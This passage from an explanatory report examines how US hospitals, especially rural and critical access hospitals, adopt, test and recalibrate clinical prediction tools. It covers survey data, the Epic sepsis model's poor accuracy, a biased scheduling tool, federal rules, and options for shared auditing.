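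Recalibrating a tool on data from a few local patients can remove the worst of its error. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested an open model that runs on a laptop and returns probabilities directly. It ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital better than a conventional model trained for the task (C-statistics of 0.926 and 0.902), but its predicted risks were wrong by an average of 29 percentage points. Refitting two numbers on 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes cut the average error to 0.7 percentage points.

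Correcting an error of 29 points takes far fewer patients than showing that a tool is accurate to within a point or two, which is why the guideline in the Tennessee study required over 15,000. A low average error is also easy to achieve when few patients die. If the death rate is 3%, giving every patient a risk of 3% would produce an average error near zero but be useless for choosing whom to treat. At that rate, the 200 patients would include only about six deaths, too few to estimate the slope with any confidence.

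The MedJev test was also easier than a test at a new hospital would be, because the developers had adapted the model using clinical notes from the same Boston hospital that treated the test patients. A rural clinic's notes might be shorter, use different abbreviations and lack test results. A clinic that wants to try such a model still needs recorded outcomes from two separate groups of patients, one to correct the predicted risks and the other to check the correction.

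## Who gets these tools, and who checks them?

Auditing and recalibrating a tool takes analysts, data and time. US hospitals short of all three are the least likely to have a prediction tool, and those that have one are less likely than other hospitals to test it.

### Which hospitals have a tool

In the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, 71% of responding hospitals said they used a predictive model inside their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

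| Hospitals | Used a predictive model in 2023 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Critical access | 46% | 50% |
| All others | 74% | 80% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Members of a hospital system | 81% | 86% |

Use of prediction tools grew everywhere, but the gaps changed little. The gap between rural and urban hospitals shrank from 29 percentage points to 25, while the gap between critical access hospitals and other hospitals grew from 28 to 30. Only about half of the hospitals responded to the 2024 survey. A hospital counted as a user if it used even one model, including an old intensive-care formula such as APACHE IV, and the figures do not show how often staff looked at the results.

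Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of the 2,203 hospitals they analysed used predictive models in 2025. This figure is not comparable with the 71% for 2024, because it includes models that run outside the health record and counts hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, whereas the 2024 figure left those hospitals out. The 2025 share for models inside the record was 57%, which is also not comparable with the 71%.

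Richwine and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a hospital mattered when the others were held constant.

| Characteristic | Difference in use of predictive models |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a hospital system | +24 points |
| Uses Epic's record system | +21 points |
| Has over 400 beds instead of under 100 | +14 points |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +13 points |
| Critical access hospital | −8 points |
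| Located in the most deprived fifth of areas | −6 points |
| Urban instead of rural | No difference |

Rural hospitals seem to lag because more of them are small, independent and short of money, and fewer use Epic. Rural location may still matter more than the last row suggests, since critical access hospitals are mostly rural and have their own row. The Epic figure may reflect the prediction tools that come with Epic's system, which a hospital can switch on. But a hospital that can afford Epic can probably afford analysts too, and adjusting for operating margin removes only part of that advantage.

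The same survey shows that small hospitals can adopt new software quickly. By 2025, 77% of hospitals had generative AI, which produces text, and critical access hospitals were not significantly behind. Its most common use was drafting notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. Richwine and colleagues suggest that such software spreads more easily because it depends less on well-organised data and seems less risky.

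### Are patients worse off without one?

Distance is another measure of access. Johnson's doctoral dissertation, *The great equalizer?* (2026), combined the association's 2024 data with health statistics for all 3,143 US counties. About 71% of Americans live within 30 minutes of a hospital that uses AI. The worst-served tenth would have to travel about 61 miles to reach one, although they live only about 11 miles from a hospital of some kind.

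Patients don't travel 61 miles for a readmission score, so the distance matters here only because it means that these people's nearest hospital usually has no AI. The dissertation also concentrates on generative AI and robotics, and a hospital may count as using AI without having any tool that predicts illness.

Johnson estimates that counties lose fewer years of life to early death where hospitals use AI to automate routine tasks, and also where hospitals use robots. Automating routine tasks seems unlikely to have a large effect on deaths across a county. Prosperous counties tend to have healthier residents and hospitals that can afford new technology, and statistical adjustment may not have removed that difference. Many people also use a hospital outside their county.

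*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes a study that followed 70 federal hospital quality measures from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals that used AI showed favourable trends in pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions, but unfavourable trends in readmissions and compliance with sepsis treatment standards. Readmission and sepsis are among the most common targets of prediction tools. The study was observational, so AI may not have caused any of these trends. There is no firm estimate of what patients lose when their hospital has no prediction tool.

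### Who tests the tools they have

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues used the 2023 survey to study how hospitals test their models. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had done so for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. The researchers thought that others might skip testing because of its cost, because they lacked the technical skill or a financial incentive, or because they believed that the models were harmless or that nobody required a test.

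The 44% figure appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias. Another 29% tested some or a few, so the figure doesn't mean that more than half of hospitals did no bias testing.

By 2024 more hospitals were testing all or most of their models, but the increase was uneven.

| Hospitals that use models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
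| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| All others | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Members of a system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |

In one year, the gap in accuracy testing between critical access hospitals and other hospitals grew from 4 to 15 percentage points, and the gap between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 to 35. The 2024 percentages for critical access and independent hospitals have margins of error of about 6 or 7 points, and different hospitals replied each year, so the true changes could be smaller. Still, the gap in testing seems to be widening while the gap in adoption stays about the same.

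Multiplying the figures for use and testing suggests that about 33% of system members run models without having tested most of them for bias, compared with 26% of independent hospitals. Untested models are therefore not mainly a problem of small hospitals. Independent hospitals have fewer untested models because most have no models. Only about 11% of independent hospitals use models and have tested most of them for bias, compared with 53% of system members.

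### What counts as a test

A hospital can report a local test in the survey without having learned much about its rural patients, because the questions cover tests using data from "your hospital or health system". A rural satellite can truthfully answer yes if the main hospital, 60 miles away, ran the test on its own patients. In the Tennessee network described earlier, a calibrator fitted at the main hospital did not work as well at the satellites.

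The question on bias gives differences between races or medical conditions as examples, along with unspecified "other factors". A hospital that compared Black and White patients but never looked at distance would count as having tested for bias. Hospitals also reported their own practices, and MedTech Dive notes that excitement about AI and concern about bias may have led some to overstate what they do. In 2024, 21% of hospitals with models did not know whether anyone had tested those models for bias.

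Nong's study found that hospitals were less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care. Administrative tools can also harm patients. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool that predicted who would miss an appointment, using characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The software double-booked the slots of patients who were likely to miss them, so if both patients came, each had less time with the clinician. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the health system stopped double-booking and offered these patients flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare.

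The same could easily happen to rural patients. Suppose a model learns that people who live two hours away miss more appointments. If the clinic double-books their appointments, those who do make the journey are the most likely to get a rushed visit. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this harm, because its predictions may be correct. Among hospitals with predictive models, the share using them for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024.

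### Why a vendor's model still needs a local test

Small hospitals mostly buy their predictive models. In 2024, 90% of the critical access hospitals that used such models had at least one from the company that supplied their electronic health record. Among hospitals with models, 23% of independent hospitals had developed any themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals in health systems. Nong argues in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) that rural hospitals are buying products "off the shelf" that vendors may have designed for very different patients.

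Wide use of a product does not show that it works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had a C-statistic of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. On those figures, for every 1,000 stays, the model would have caught 22 of about 66 sepsis cases, missed the other 44 and raised about 160 false alarms.

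Staff had not noticed, because clinicians see one alert at a time and rarely learn which patients the tool missed. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in healthcare AI to differences between the patients a tool is tested on and those the hospital treats.

Even a small hospital could have discovered a failure this large. If sepsis were equally common at the hospital with 905 patients a year from the earlier sections, about 60 patients would have it and the model would catch about 20. The 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity would run from 23% to 46%, which would show that it was missing more than half of the cases. Ruling out small errors is harder and requires the large samples discussed earlier.

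Epic's second version is trained on each health system's own patients, which should help. But the vendor cannot know in advance that a hospital's laboratory closes at night or that its nurse has time for only 60 visits.

### The $50 billion programme

Much more software is about to reach rural hospitals. Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program in 2025 to give states $50 billion over five years, an average of $1 billion per state. *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026) reports that states are using some of the money to expand the use of AI in rural health organisations. It also reports that several reviews found little evidence that AI improves health or access to care in rural areas, and that it is unclear how well states will track and share the results of what they buy.

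Two US health officials have promoted AI products that differ from the prediction tools described here. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that AI nurses could provide "concierge care" to rural patients. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, recommended AI avatars that connect people with mental health services. Evidence about a sepsis or readmission score is of little use in judging whether either product would work.

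Some rural residents are sceptical. Tara Haffner, who lives in Hot Springs, South Dakota, a city of about 3,400 people, told reporters that she accepted AI for some purposes but not for her own healthcare, because she worried about mistakes and wanted her care to stay between her and her doctor. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a rural hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, said AI was already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. These are individual views rather than poll results, and they are compatible, since software can save clinicians time even if patients don't trust its advice.

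Funding for software does not necessarily cover the work of checking it. Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, reports that an Oklahoma researcher found rural hospitals were slow to adopt AI. The researcher wants investment in those that cannot afford to evaluate it and introduce it safely.

States could get much of the necessary evidence cheaply if they plan for it before buying a tool. Suppose a state pays for the same tool at 30 hospitals like the one with 905 patients, and each hospital reports how many ill patients the tool flagged and how many it missed. Together they would have about 2,700 patients with the outcome each year. If a fifth of those patients live far away, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity between distant and nearby patients would be about 5 points, compared with 25 at one hospital. The state could also choose at random which 15 hospitals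 get the tool first and compare their patients' outcomes with those at the other 15, which is possible only until all 30 have it.

### What the law requires

US law gives rural patients little specific protection from a tool that works badly for them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and a 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools", including prediction tools that guide care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

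That list does not include living in a rural area. A hospital could therefore keep a tool that misses most ill people in remote areas without breaking the rule, unless the errors also fell on a protected group, such as older people or an Indigenous community. The duty to search for risky tools also depends on their inputs. The cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a search for tools with race as an input would have missed it, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

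Since January 2025, a second federal rule has required companies that sell certified health record systems to tell customers how they validated their decision support tools and what they did to reduce bias. According to MedTech Dive, the rule covers predictive tools that are not regulated as medical devices. In December 2025, the office that issued the rule proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Each hospital would then have to negotiate with its vendor for the same information, and small hospitals have the least bargaining power.

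Disclosure helps a hospital compare the patients a tool was trained on with its own patients, an early step in an audit, but it does not show how the tool performs locally. Nong and colleagues also pointed out that federal regulation did not cover models that hospitals develop themselves.

For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, the European Union's AI Act calls for training and test data that take account of the geographical setting where the system will be used. A developer who sells to remote clinics would struggle to meet that standard with records from city hospitals alone. The World Health Organization cannot make binding rules for such products, but its guidance includes equity as a core principle. For large generative models, the guidance recommends independent audits after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race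 and disability.

### Four ways to supply the missing expertise

Most small hospitals will never employ a statistician, so someone else has to do part of the work of checking these tools. Governments and hospitals have four main options for arranging this, and no trial has compared them.

| Approach | Cost to a small hospital | Evidence | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared audit service | Low if a state pays | A precedent in the move to electronic records | Hospitals that cannot extract their data |
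| Hub hospital | Low for members of its system | System members test more often, but a hub's results may not carry over | Independent hospitals |
| Duties on vendors | No direct cost, though prices may rise | Little so far | Hospitals that build or modify their own models |
| Tiered requirements | Lowest | Proposals only | Patients harmed by a tool that was wrongly classed as low-risk |

A shared audit service would employ a few analysts to test tools for many hospitals. Nong suggests basing it on the regional extension centers, which the federal government set up to help medical practices and hospitals adopt electronic records. If six staff cost $150,000 a year each and serve 30 hospitals, the service would cost $900,000 a year, or $30,000 per hospital. An analyst for every hospital would cost $4.5 million a year. Over five years, the shared service would cost less than half of one per cent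 of an average state's share of the rural programme. It could also pool results across hospitals. The main obstacle is that the hospitals use different record systems, so analysts might spend most of the first year making the data comparable.

A hub hospital already has the analysts to test these tools, but it has to test them separately on its satellites' patients, since its own patients will otherwise dominate the results. In the 2025 survey, 29% of the hospitals were independent and had no hub. An independent hospital may hesitate to show its failures to a larger competitor.

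Requirements on vendors would reach many small hospitals despite those hospitals' weak bargaining power, because nine in ten critical access hospitals with predictive models get at least one from their electronic health record vendor. A regulator could require these vendors to publish results for critical access hospitals separately. In the Massachusetts study of Epic's second sepsis model, two such hospitals had 102 sepsis cases in just over five months. A vendor with 100 similar customers could collect about 5,000 cases in the same time, enough to measure sensitivity to within about one percentage point. Because vendors have an interest in good results, an outside body would need to set the method and check the figures. Local problems, such as missing blood results at night, would still need a local check.

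Tiered requirements are lighter for small hospitals or for tools that can do less harm. For example, a critical access hospital might only have to count missing inputs, run the tool for a few months without using its predictions in care, and review the cases it missed, while the vendor or a large hospital measures calibration precisely. Deciding which tools belong in the lower tier is difficult. A regulator who put all administrative software there would have exempted the scheduling tool in San Francisco from the stricter requirements.

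The vendor duty and the shared service complement each other best. Vendors have data on enough patients to find small errors that affect many hospitals, and a shared service can find large errors specific to one hospital. Relying on hubs alone would mostly help hospitals that already do better.

### Would strict rules do more harm than good?

Strict testing requirements could keep useful tools away from the patients who need them most. A precise audit costs about the same at a hospital with 25 beds as at one with 500, so it costs far more per patient at the smaller one. If a rule required the 3,460 patients needed for a precise observed-to-expected ratio, a hospital with 905 patients a year would need nearly four years to reach that number. Many small hospitals would give up on the tool and continue with their current care, which is also unaudited.

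A clinic that waits for a tool can miss many ill people. In the earlier example, a clinic with time for 60 visits found 30 ill people with a tool and a ranked list, and 6 by choosing at random. If the clinic has 1,000 new patients every month, it finds 24 fewer ill people for each month of delay, or 576 fewer over two years.

That calculation assumes the tool works and that finding people helps them. The first Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases, and the trial of CV Wizard in community clinics found no overall benefit. A hospital that installs a poor sepsis tool may also be slower to improve detection than a hospital without one, because staff believe the tool is detecting cases.

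A useful check need not take years. In the example, a three-month silent run would leave 72 ill people unfound instead of 576, and it would reveal whether the tool gave no score to half of the patients or flagged almost everyone. The hospital could then use the tool to offer extra visits while it collects more outcome data, provided it doesn't withhold care because of a low score. Tools used to decide who goes home from an emergency department, or who loses a place in a programme, justify a longer wait because an error takes away care the patient would otherwise have had.

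Some clinics cannot manage even a short silent run because they have no one to extract the records. Forbidding them to use a tool would penalize them for the same shortage that made the tool attractive. Regulators could instead make whoever pays for the software responsible for the run. A state that spends federal money on a prediction tool for a 20-bed hospital can afford to send an analyst there for a week.
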